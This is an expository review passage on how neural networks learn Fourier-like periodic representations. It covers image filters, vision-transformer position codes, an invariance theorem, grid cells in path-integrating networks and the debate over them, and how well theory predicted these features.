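Almost anything can appear anywhere in a natural photograph, so the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on the distance between them. The eigenvectors of the matrix of pixel correlations, which are the images' principal components, are therefore close to Fourier modes. The first components have the lowest frequencies because natural images vary most at low frequencies.

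Olshausen and Field computed principal components for 8-by-8 patches of natural images. The components extended across the whole patch, and few resembled known receptive fields in the visual cortex. Noise with the same strength at each frequency as natural images, but with random phases, produced components that looked identical. This noise has no edges, so the components contain no information about edges.

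Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, explain that an edge depends on how the phases of different waves line up. For example, the sum

sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + …

has a sharp step at x = 0 because every wave rises through zero there. Shifting each wave by a random amount destroys the step but leaves the strength at each frequency unchanged. Correlations between pairs of pixels depend only on those strengths, so a method that uses nothing else can't detect edges.

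In sparse coding, the shape of the learned patterns depends on what the images contain as well as on the penalty for using many patterns. Describing one edge takes many full waves but only a few local stripes, so the penalty favours local stripes when images contain edges. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images from a few full gratings, the same procedure learned full gratings, and when they built images from isolated bright pixels, it learned single pixels. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) points out that many of the filters learned from photographs are shifted copies of one another. The set of filters therefore reflects translation symmetry even though each filter is local.

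*On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) studies networks whose first-layer neurons can use every pixel. Repeatedly training such a network on photographs and deleting its smallest weights left neurons that each used only a small area of the image. This did not happen with artificial images that had the same averages and pairwise correlations as the photographs but no more complex statistical structure.

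### Networks that learn full waves

Some networks learn full waves from photographs. In contrastive learning, a network receives two altered copies of an image and learns to give them similar outputs, while giving different images different outputs. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) analysed a small network that slides its filters across the image, squares the results, averages them over all positions and takes weighted sums. They proved that sinusoidal filters are optimal for a slightly simplified loss if the images have the same statistics at every position and the alterations are shifts with added noise, changes of brightness or contrast, and blur.

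The averaging step helps explain this. If V(k) and H(k) are the DFTs of an image and a filter with N pixels each, and the image wraps around at its edges, the total of the squared outputs is

(1/N) Σ |H(k)|² |V(k)|².

Summing a filter's squared responses across an image is equivalent to adding up the image's power at every frequency, weighted by the filter's power at that frequency. A local filter combines many frequencies in this sum, while a sinusoidal filter measures only one. In natural images, power at different frequencies is nearly independent, so measuring each frequency separately gives the network distinct information.

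Torralba and Weiss then trained networks with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels on three collections of photographs and six of synthetic images. When the two copies of an image were shifted crops of equal size, the filters became sinusoids in every case. They also became sinusoids on centred photographs of faces, whose statistics depend on position, apparently because averaging over the image discards information about position.

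The filters became much more local with the alterations used in leading systems, including crops of varying size and shape. The change of scale may be one reason. Enlarging an image lowers the frequency of every wave in it, so a filter tuned to one frequency can miss a pattern that a Gabor filter still detects. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) includes a theorem that Gabor functions are the best filters for tolerating both shifts and changes of scale when a network pools their outputs within a window.

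The full waves were not especially useful for recognising objects. For most alterations, the networks with ReLU neurons did about as well as a simple method that keeps 32 principal components and rescales them to have similar variance. The networks with local filters captured more than that method did.

### Position vectors in vision transformers

Waves could also appear in how a vision transformer represents position. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, split images into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. The network adds a learned vector to each patch to record its position. In DeiT, a later model, these vectors are most similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column, according to *Learning from Synthetic InSAR with Vision Transformers* (2022).

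In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four models that use learned position vectors and divide images into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first two layers and found 18 to 24 features per model that were tied to particular rows or columns. In their main model, nine of the ten row features each covered one or two adjacent rows, and the column features were similar. Deleting all 20 row and column features reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while deleting 20 random features left it at 99.1%. Moving the position features between patches, without changing the image, lowered the models' accuracy on ImageNet by 24 to 31 percentage points, which shows that the models use position information to recognise objects.

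Waves and bands of rows could both describe the same position vectors. A sparse autoencoder can split a smooth curve into separate slices, as it does with the circle of weekdays. If the similarity between two patches depends mainly on how many rows and columns separate them, the principal components of those vectors will be close to waves. The bands are therefore good evidence that rows and columns have separate representations, but weak evidence against periodic structure.

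*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) provides a little direct evidence of waves in DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. It separates attention into patterns that depend on position and patterns that depend on content. Some of the purely positional patterns look like waves across the image, while others distinguish left from right or top from bottom. The paper shows selected examples and does not test whether the waves affect the output.

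The position code also changes with depth. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that it occupies many dimensions in DINOv2's early layers but only about two in the last layers. Two dimensions can hold a row and a column coordinate but can't also hold ripples. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* plots the code's three main directions and shows a flat sheet at every layer of DINOv2. The findings are compatible because a plot of three directions can't show further dimensions. In a similar transformer trained with labels, the sheet collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

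Many newer vision transformers use rotary encoding, with separate rotations for rows and columns, so their designers build in the periodic functions. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the row rotations in four such models, a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's row fell to chance, while accuracy for the column stayed within 7 points of normal. The rotations encode only offsets between patches, so the models need a reference point to work out absolute position, and they seem to use the edge of the image. In an early layer, probes for row and column were 95 to 100% accurate for patches on the border but only 14 to 56% for patches in the interior.

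### A theorem about invariant networks

Marchetti and colleagues derive waves from invariance instead of image statistics. A network is invariant to a group of transformations if none of them changes its output. In the simplest case, a single neuron with complex weights W(x) computes the weighted sum of n pixels arranged in a ring and outputs the sum's squared magnitude.

Shifting the image by one pixel has the same effect as shifting the weights by one pixel in the opposite direction. If the neuron is invariant, the shifted weights must give the same output as the original weights for every image. For this kind of neuron, this requires the shifted weights to equal the original weights multiplied by some complex number u of size 1. Each step around the ring then multiplies the weight by u. After n steps the weight returns to its starting value, so uⁿ = 1 and u = e^(2πik/n) for some whole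 number k. The weights therefore form a Fourier mode, and the output is the image's power at frequency k.

The general theorem covers any finite group, with irreps in place of waves. For each transformation g, the weights of unit i must have the form

Wᵢ(g) = Aᵢ ρᵢ(g)†,

where ρᵢ is an irrep, Aᵢ is a fixed matrix and † means transposing a matrix and taking complex conjugates. If the weights are also orthonormal, up to an overall scale, the network contains every irrep, and its weights form the group's complete Fourier transform, apart from the fixed matrices.

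The theorem assumes complex weights, exact invariance, and what Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries. This last assumption means that if two sets of weights have the same size in each unit and compute the same function, they can differ only by a unitary matrix in each unit, the equivalent of u in the example. Each unit's weights must also be able to produce every possible output of that unit. If the output is a single complex number, this means the weights aren't all zero.

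The experiments used random signals instead of images. Each training pair consisted of a signal and a transformed copy, and the network learned to give both the same output. The loss also penalised weights that were not orthonormal. Marchetti and colleagues tested three groups: addition mod 6, three independent on-off switches, and the symmetries of a triangle. They reconstructed each group's composition table by multiplying the learned weights for two transformations and finding the transformation whose weights were closest to the product. All three tables were correct. With noise in the data, most of 20 runs still recovered the table until the noise was about half as large as the signal. These results show that training can find the predicted weights, but the networks and the loss were designed to fit the theorem.

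Ordinary classifiers only partly meet its conditions. Their weights are real, so in the example above u could only be 1 or −1, and the weights would have to be constant or alternate in sign. Neurons with real weights can measure other frequencies in pairs, with one applying a cosine filter, the other a sine filter, and their squared outputs added together, as in a classic model of cells in the visual cortex. Shifting a photograph also pushes some pixels out of the frame, so invariance is only approximate. For approximate invariance, Marchetti and colleagues prove only that the composition table can be recovered, and only within certain limits.

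The theorem's conclusion also need not hold for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position. If such a network averages each filter's outputs over an image that wraps around, shifting the image doesn't change the result, whatever the filter looks like. The deep-network version of the theorem excludes this case because it requires later layers to weight each first-layer neuron differently, and averaging weights them all equally. Invariance to shifts therefore can't by itself explain the striped filters in these classifiers. Marchetti and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover local waves such as Gabor filters.

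### Edge filters and modular addition

Edge filters and the circles in modular addition networks both reflect translation symmetry. Shifting a scene leaves the correlations between its pixels roughly unchanged, and adding the same number to one input and to the answer leaves an addition table unchanged. But an edge filter only takes a weighted sum of pixels to describe what is in the image, and has no second angle to add as an addition network does. Edge filters are more like GPT-2's representations of the months, whose arrangement appears to come from the statistics of the input.

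The representation of curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014, more closely resembles the number circles. Researchers had already found neurons in it that each detect curves at a particular orientation. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder that groups directions into blocks, and found that a single block of 16 directions covered every orientation. When they rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. Waves with one, two and three cycles per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the activity's variance, very different from a random baseline. The two-cycle wave has the same value for a curve and for the same curve upside down, which may be why some curve neurons respond to both.

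These are Fourier features of a periodic quantity. They don't show that the network calculates with angles, because any evenly spaced set of neurons with smooth, broad tuning would also produce mostly low-frequency waves. Stronger evidence would come from rotating the block's activity by a fixed angle and checking whether later layers respond as if the curve itself had rotated.

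## Grid patterns in networks trained to navigate

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire whenever the animal reaches one of many places in a room. These places lie at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. Torkel Hafting and colleagues described the pattern in rats in 2005. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which connects to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, which each fire at only one or a few locations.

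A grid cell's pattern is close to a sum of three plane waves, each of which is a set of parallel stripes across the floor:

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x), with k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0.

Here x is the animal's position, and the vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ give the waves' directions and frequencies. The vectors have equal lengths, so the stripes cross at 60 degrees. The sum reaches 3 where three crests meet and never falls below −1.5. Stripes 52 cm apart produce peaks 60 cm apart.

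Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in one module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. A module therefore gives the animal's position within a repeating tile, much as a circle of period 10 gives only the last digit of a number. Combining modules with different spacings narrows down the position.

Rodents can find their way home in a roughly straight line without external cues. They do this by path integration, which means adding up their own movements to keep a running estimate of position. Burak and Fiete (2008), in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, designed a network that path-integrates with grid-like activity. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite an experiment in which disrupting mice's grid cells impaired their path integration.

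### Two networks that learned to track position

In 2018, two groups trained recurrent networks to path-integrate without building grids into the connections. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, gave a network of 100 units the speed and direction of a simulated animal and trained it to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Some units developed grid-like patterns, while others responded along walls or in stripes. The grids were rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones. Real grid cells usually fire in triangular lattices even in square arenas.

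Cueva and Wei saw grids only when they also added noise, penalised high activity, and often set the speed to zero so that the network had to hold its position in memory.

In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a larger network in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds of movement, its average position error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) passed a statistical test for hexagonal symmetry, and the average over 100 repeat runs was 23%. Training used 50% dropout in that layer, and no grids appeared without dropout or another form of regularization.

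DeepMind, where most of the team worked, announced that the grid units had "spontaneously emerged". Other researchers found the result less robust. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) reports that the units' grid scores were no higher than those of smoothed random noise. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) found that training a similar network with more than the original 10 examples per step drastically reduced the number of grid cells.

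### Waves in the targets

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, attributed these patterns to the training targets. The network's output layer must produce the place-cell targets from weighted sums of its hidden units. With a limited number of hidden units, the best choice is the leading eigenvectors of a table of how similar the target activity is at each pair of locations. If the simulated place cells cover the room evenly, each entry depends only on the displacement between the two locations, so the eigenvectors are approximately plane waves.

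The shape of the targets determines which waves are strongest. If each simulated place cell has a broad Gaussian bump of activity, the longest waves dominate. In a square room these run parallel to the walls, and two of them add up to a square grid like those Cueva and Wei found.

Sorscher and colleagues also used targets with a surround, in which activity is high at the centre of a place cell's field and suppressed in a ring around it. Subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one gives this shape. If the two bumps have equal totals, they cancel at frequency zero, and the strongest waves have an intermediate frequency. If the wide bump also has twice the standard deviation of the narrow one, the strongest waves have a period of about 6.5 times the narrow bump's standard deviation. For a standard deviation of 12 cm, the period is 78 cm, and a triangular grid built from such waves would have peaks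 91 cm apart.

Waves of this period are equally strong in every direction, so the network can combine them in any proportion, and the resulting pattern is usually irregular. Requiring activity to be non-negative favours the triangular lattice. The table compares three patterns, each scaled so that its average squared value is 1.

| Pattern | Number of waves | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
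| Stripes | 1 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Square grid | 2 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Triangular grid | 3 | 2.45 | −1.22 |

The triangular grid dips least below zero. In their proof, Sorscher and colleagues approximate the penalty on negative values by a power series. Its cubic term favours sets of three waves whose frequency vectors add to zero, and three vectors of equal length add to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle.

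Experiments with three kinds of network agreed with the theory. Broad bumps led to square grids, surrounds led to irregular patterns, and surrounds with nonnegative activity led to triangular grids. One of the networks received place-cell activity directly and had no movement to integrate, so path integration was not necessary for the triangular pattern.

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a path-integrating network uses its grid units to track position. Removing the most grid-like units made tracking much worse, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect.

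### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed the claim that training on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, optimizer, targets and random initialization. They counted a network as successful if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit's grid score passed a threshold.

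Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few passed this lenient test for grids. The main text gives no percentage for either result. Any percentage would depend on the mix of settings, and Schaeffer and colleagues had concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. The form of the target made the most difference:

| Target | Grid units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates, or distance and angle | None |
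| Gaussian bumps | None |
| Narrow bump minus wide bump, equal heights | None |
| Narrow bump minus wide bump, adjusted heights | Rare |
| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with varied sizes and numbers of fields | None |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the earlier papers described subtracting bumps of equal height, while the papers' code subtracted softmaxes. A softmax rescales a set of values so that they add up to 1, so the difference between two softmaxes adds up to 0. The difference between a wide bump and a narrow bump of equal height doesn't, because the wide bump has a larger total.

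Networks did not always develop grids even when the target contained the right frequencies. Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range of adjusted heights where the theory predicts grids, and only one of 1,086 runs had higher grid scores than networks trained on softmax targets. Two other runs with the same settings as that run but different random starts had poor scores.

The last row of the table matters for biology because real place cells often have several fields, and these vary in size. Networks trained on such targets tracked position just as accurately but did not develop grids. The networks with grids almost always had only one module, and its spacing was determined by the width of the target bumps, which the researchers had chosen.

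### The reply

*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes and answers a published response from Sorscher and colleagues. According to the paper, Sorscher and colleagues treated the objection as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already explained the new results. They also presented evidence that grids survive changes in target width, and new code that produced grids from Gaussian targets.

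The argument about the theory is partly convincing. The 2019 paper had said that the lattice depends on the targets, so networks that lack grids when trained on other targets don't refute the theory. The 2023 paper's brief summary also describes surrounds as essential, although its highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative firing.

Schaeffer and colleagues were less convinced by the new experiments. The response had varied the target width only from 11 to 13 cm, while their own tests had covered 8 to 20 cm. When they repeated their test with networks as large as those in the response, the grids were still sensitive to width. The new code for Gaussian targets used a different architecture with 50% dropout and produced square lattices. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network still path-integrated well. Networks with nonnegative activity also often contained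 square grids alongside triangular ones, contrary to the theory.

The theory therefore identifies which frequencies a target favours, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a given network will develop grids. Its relevance to the brain is also doubtful. Dorrell and Whittington note that researchers have not observed place cells with the required surrounds, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from the grids in trained networks.

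### What path integration adds

Later models produced triangular grids without surrounds. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) adjusts the velocity input so that steps of equal length move the network's internal state equally far, whatever their direction. This adjustment was crucial for triangular grids in several types of recurrent network. But the adjustment is another constraint, and Dorrell and Whittington show that a related requirement to preserve distances also favours waves of an intermediate frequency.

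They argue that path integration explains a different property of grid cells, the shared orientation within a module. Models that only encode position can produce triangular lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Adding path integration aligns them. In one mathematical version, a matrix W has to update the code g for any step Δx:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x.

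Because the same matrix must work everywhere in the room, the code has to consist of a small number of Fourier features. Waves make it easy to shift a code for text position for much the same reason.

The number of modules depends on how the model rewards a code for distinguishing positions. A linear objective keeps rewarding greater separation between positions that are already easy to distinguish. A nonlinear one stops doing so, which leaves more incentive to separate positions that the code still confuses. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best nonnegative codes when neurons are scarce:

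| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, place cells were best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules arise as the best solution. One is from Dorrell's group, and the other is from Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized the earlier models but also found conditions under which training produces grids.

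Researchers disagree about what the grid units do in standard recurrent networks. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies in which networks could path-integrate without them, apparently with units that have striped patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the damage Sorscher and colleagues saw when they removed grid units. A 2025 analysis by Chu and colleagues suggests that the striped units track movement along two separate directions and the network then combines them into grids because the target favours grids. Measured connections in the brain instead support a mechanism that uses cells sensitive to both grid position and heading. No trained network has reproduced that mechanism, so grid patterns in a network do not imply that it performs the same computation as the brain.

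### Testing claims of emergence

Researchers who claim that a representation emerges from a task need to report how often it fails to appear and under which settings. Banino and colleagues' 100 repeat runs showed that their result was reliable for one set of choices, but not whether it depended on those choices. Their separate runs without regularization showed that it depended on regularization, and varying the batch size and the targets would have revealed more. Cueva and Wei's finding that grid patterns did not appear without noise or an activity penalty was also informative, because it showed that path integration alone was not enough to produce them.

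Researchers also need to check whether the target already contains the pattern. They can take the target's Fourier transform before training, then train a network on the same target without the task that supposedly produces the pattern. Sorscher and colleagues trained such a network, without movement input, and it still developed triangular grids. The Fourier spikes in language models' number embeddings need the same check, because raw token counts have them too. Modular addition provides stronger evidence that networks learn periodic patterns, because its one-hot inputs and answers don't favour any frequency.

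A match with brain recordings also needs a baseline. Sorscher and colleagues found that their network's units predicted the activity of rat neurons almost as well as neurons from another rat did. But random patterns with the same averages and correlations as the recordings predicted it about as well as the network's units, so the match is weak evidence that the network and the brain developed grids for the same reason.

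## How much could be predicted before looking

Fourier features are easy to explain once found, so it is hard to tell how much theory could have predicted. A prediction is a claim made before the measurement that could refute it. A retrodiction is a theoretical explanation of a result the theorists already knew. An existence proof shows that a network could solve a task in a certain way, perhaps by writing out the weights, but does not show that training produces that solution. Many papers present the theory first regardless of the order in which the work was done, so their layout is a poor guide to which of these they offer.

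A forecast can also be about any of four things: the basis (whether the network contains waves or irreps at all), the particular frequencies, the circuit that turns inputs into answers, and whether the network uses the structure. A correct forecast about one can be wrong about the others. The two networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* have the same basis but different circuits, and GPT-2 represents the months in circles although it can't do calendar arithmetic.

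### Modular addition before 2022

Paccanaro and Hinton described a circular solution to modular addition in 2000, 22 years before anyone worked out the Clock algorithm. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, they represented each number by a short vector and each operation, such as "+3", by a matrix. Training adjusted both until the matrix times the vector was closest to the vector for the right answer. They noted that a solution for addition mod 10 is easy to write by hand, with the numbers 36 degrees apart on a circle and "+3" as a rotation by 108 degrees. That rotation takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7.

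After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system got all 90 right. It had learned the same circular basis as the handwritten solution, but with a different frequency. Adding 1 turned a number by −108 degrees instead of 36, so neighbours on the circle differed by 3.

The system did not predict the circuit, because its designers had built in matrix-vector multiplication, whereas an ordinary network has to learn a way to multiply using its neurons or attention. Sutskever and Hinton pointed out in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships* (2008) that the system also had no link between the number 3 and the operation "+3".

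In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled finding the Fourier basis by noticing periodic patterns in a trained network and then trying a Fourier transform. Nanda wrote in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* about not having predicted or understood the algorithm in advance.

Some mathematically trained readers later found the algorithm unsurprising. In a LessWrong discussion of its "subjective mathematical naturalness", one commenter connected it to a well-known method for multiplying large numbers quickly. If a and b are written as one-hot lists, the one-hot list for their sum is the convolution of the two, and the DFT turns convolution into ordinary multiplication. Anyone could have made this argument in 2021, but the commenters were explaining a result they had already seen. The argument also suggests the wrong number of frequencies, because exact convolution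 needs all of them and Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five.

Another existing theory, neural collapse, suggested a different arrangement from the circle. It describes classifiers late in training, when the vectors for the possible answers end up equally far apart. This takes p − 1 dimensions for p answers, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts this with the two dimensions of a circle. With p = 113, equal spacing requires 112 dimensions, while five circles occupy ten.

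The conflict between neural collapse and Fourier representations largely disappears when a network uses every frequency. Circles of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, at equal strength, place every pair of numbers the same distance apart in exactly p − 1 dimensions, which is the arrangement neural collapse predicts. However, neural collapse does not predict that many networks keep only a few frequencies.

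### Items arranged in a ring

For months and weekdays, a suitable theory existed before anyone reported the circles. Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums. The networks learned which features belong to which items. The researchers arranged the items in structures such as trees, clusters and rings, so that nearby items tended to share features. For a ring, the table of similarities is circulant, and the network learns Fourier modes, starting with the lowest frequency. This order depends on depth, because a network with a single layer of weights would learn all the modes at nearly the same time.

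Engels and colleagues reported the month circles six years later. Someone predicting them from the theorem would also have had to guess that text associates neighbouring months more strongly than distant ones, and that the result carries over to nonlinear language models. The theorem can't be used to predict whether a model calculates with the circle.

The theory also does not imply the circles in modular addition. In a complete addition table, each value of a occurs equally often with every possible answer, and so does each value of b. A network that computes only weighted sums therefore has no pattern to learn. The circles come from how a and b combine, which the theory does not cover.

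The later work on language statistics includes both predictions and derivations of results that were already known. Storan and colleagues derived the circle of fifths for chords, but a 2021 study of about 89,000 popular songs had already found it. The group also left four of the possible irreducible representations out of its forecast because it knew they were weak in the data. If the word counts are symmetric, the shape of the word vectors follows mathematically, so only the symmetry and the behaviour of other models remain to be tested.

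The result for stars is closer to a real prediction, because the sphere was already known but the more complicated harmonics were not. The evidence for the second set of harmonics was much weaker in the four astronomy books that Storan and colleagues used than in the language model. In the books, the similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.27 for shuffled objects.

### The record so far

| Case | What theory foresaw | Source of the forecast | Timing | What failed or stayed open |
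|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Numbers on a circle, additions as rotations | Handwritten solution of Paccanaro and Hinton | Before, in 2000 | The frequencies, and how neurons multiply |
| Modular multiplication and permutations | Waves in the logarithm; irreps | Group theory | After the addition result | Which irreps win, and whether networks multiply matrices |
| Number tokens | Periods that depend on the number base | Chinese remainder theorem | After researchers knew of periods 2, 5 and 10 | No readable remainders in base 16 |
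| Months and weekdays | Circles, slowest wave first | Linear networks with ring-structured data | Before, but without mentioning language models | Whether models calculate with the circles |
| Stars and constellations | Further harmonics beyond the sphere | Symmetry of word statistics | After the sphere, before the harmonics | Expected order missing in two of seven models |
| Sums in language models | Addition by rotation | Clock algorithm in small networks | Before the tests on language models | The multiplication step; month sums use base-10 periods |
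| Text positions | Shifts as rotations | Reasoning behind the 2017 position code | Before studies of learned codes | No periodic pattern in most OPT models |
| Image filters | Local stripes | Sparse coding | Before modern image classifiers | Some networks learn full waves |
| Navigation | Lattice type from the training target | Sorscher and colleagues' theory | After the first grids, before the large tests | Grids rare even at many predicted settings |

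Predictions of the basis have been the most successful. Theory has predicted particular frequencies mainly where the data make some waves stronger than others, as with months. Circuits have been much harder to predict. Gromov's explicit weights closely resemble those of trained networks, but they came after the Clock analysis.

Predicting which features a network will use is easier if the designers supply the features. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) encoded each integer with one sine-cosine pair for each of several primes. For a modulus such as 15, the Chinese remainder theorem implies that only the pairs for 3 and 5 should matter. Across the moduli they tested, deleting a relevant pair lowered accuracy by 60 to 92 percentage points, while deleting an irrelevant one usually had no effect beyond noise. The prediction about which pairs the network would use succeeded,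 but the network didn't have to discover the waves or choose their periods.

### Universality and a shared model of reality

Forecasting would be much easier under the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020. Their evidence came from image models, many of which had the same kinds of curve detectors in their early layers. According to Chughtai and colleagues, researchers can learn about large models by taking small ones apart if the hypothesis holds, but should otherwise concentrate on automated methods that examine large models directly.

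Modular addition supports the hypothesis for the basis but not for the frequencies, which change from run to run. Even the basis has exceptions. In very wide networks, McCracken and colleagues found a few neurons whose frequencies were half of an odd number, so their waves don't complete a whole number of cycles around the circle of numbers. At the edge of the range of training settings, they also found networks that used a single frequency, even though this gives small margins.

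McCracken and colleagues therefore define universality more abstractly and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. Addition mod p is a weak test of this conjecture because every sinusoidal neuron there meets the definition. Permutations are at the other extreme, with exact cosets. The groups in between would be a harder test, but they had not been examined when the conjecture was proposed.

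Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They argue that models, including those trained on different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence comes from comparing whole tables of similarities between items.

Fu and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether models with similar representations of a concept also share the structure that makes the concept usable. They don't always, since the LSTM in the study had the spikes but no readable remainders. This doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, who used a different measure, but it means that models can agree on one measure and still differ in an important way.

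The word "reality" is also a problem for number tokens, because the usual periods reflect the decimal system. Models may represent numbers similarly partly because people agreed on a notation. Remainders mod 3 depend less on decimal notation, and they are easier to read from larger models in one family. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), Llama 3 models with about one, three and eight billion parameters scored 34, 74 and nearly 100. But Mamba, which has 2.8 billion parameters and a different architecture, scored 99, so size is only part of the explanation.

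Saxe and colleagues proved that two deep linear networks trained on the same data have identical similarity tables if both solve the task with the smallest possible weights, though their individual neurons can still differ. In experiments, networks that started from small random weights came close to this result. Networks that started from large weights learned the same outputs but had different similarity tables, so identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar representations, even on identical data.

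### Data, task or architecture

The cause of the agreement varies. For modular addition it is the task, since waves appear in transformers, recurrent networks, a diffusion model and a method without neurons, even though the full addition table is not biased toward any frequency. The architecture mainly affects how many frequencies a network keeps and how it multiplies them. The circles found for the months of the year come from the data, because simple word vectors have the same circles as language models.

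Periodic representations of number tokens require both data and a suitable architecture. Fu and colleagues trained word2vec on the same text as the LSTM and the transformer, and got a last-digit score of 29, between the scores of the other two.

The tokenizer changes the task when language models learn addition. Fu and colleagues point out that if every number and every answer fits in one token, the training examples would be the same for addition mod 1,000 as for addition mod 1,111. Such examples don't favour any period.

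In image networks, the statistics of photographs favour waves or stripes, and the training method helps determine which. In navigation, the agreement came largely from the training target researchers chose. The case of learned text positions is the least clear, because the OPT models differ from one another for no obvious reason.

### A forecast for base 12

The number-base experiments suggest that a transformer trained from random weights on multi-digit addition in base 12 should favour periods 3, 4 and 12, although this is an inference rather than a published result. Because 3 and 4 share no factor greater than 1, the remainders mod 3 and mod 4 together determine the last digit.

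In base 12, 7 + 8 is one twelve and three units, so the network has to write 3 and carry 1. On a circle of period 3, the two numbers are at 120 and 240 degrees. These add up to a full turn, so the last digit is a multiple of 3. On a circle of period 4, they are at 270 and 0 degrees. These add up to 270 degrees, so the last digit leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Of the twelve digits, only 3 satisfies both conditions.

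The forecast may be wrong, especially about period 4, because 4 is a power of 2 like 16, and the base-16 networks learned no readable remainders. Periods 4 and 6 would also give a wider margin than periods 3 and 4, even though 4 and 6 share a factor. With two equally strong circles, the right digit scores 2 for either pair, while the best wrong digit scores 1 with periods 3 and 4 but only 0.5 with periods 4 and 6.

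Sutskever and Hinton also found that training can miss a solution that splits the problem into smaller ones. They taught a system 12 additions and 12 multiplications mod 12, representing every number and operation by a matrix. Two-by-two matrices were enough for mod 3 or mod 4, so a pair of them could handle mod 12. But when Sutskever and Hinton required the system to use such pairs, training got stuck in poor solutions. With unrestricted 4-by-4 matrices, the system made no errors on 30 held-out facts in any of five runs.

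A good test would use tokens of three base-12 digits. This gives 1,728 number tokens, enough to test the probes on numbers they weren't trained on. Spikes in the Fourier spectrum would not be enough evidence on their own, because periods 3 and 4 are harmonics of 12.

The forecast would be wrong if networks trained from several random starts added accurately while probes for remainders mod 3 and mod 4 did no better than chance. If a probe could recover remainders mod 6 but not mod 3, as one would expect from a circle of period 6 alone, the explanation based on margins would become more plausible. Equally high scores for remainders mod 5 and mod 7 would also count against the forecast, since the base gives no reason to learn those. If all the probes gave the expected results but the sums stayed correct after the waves of periods 3, 4 and 12 were deleted, the forecast would be right about the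 frequencies, but there would be no evidence that the network needs them to add.
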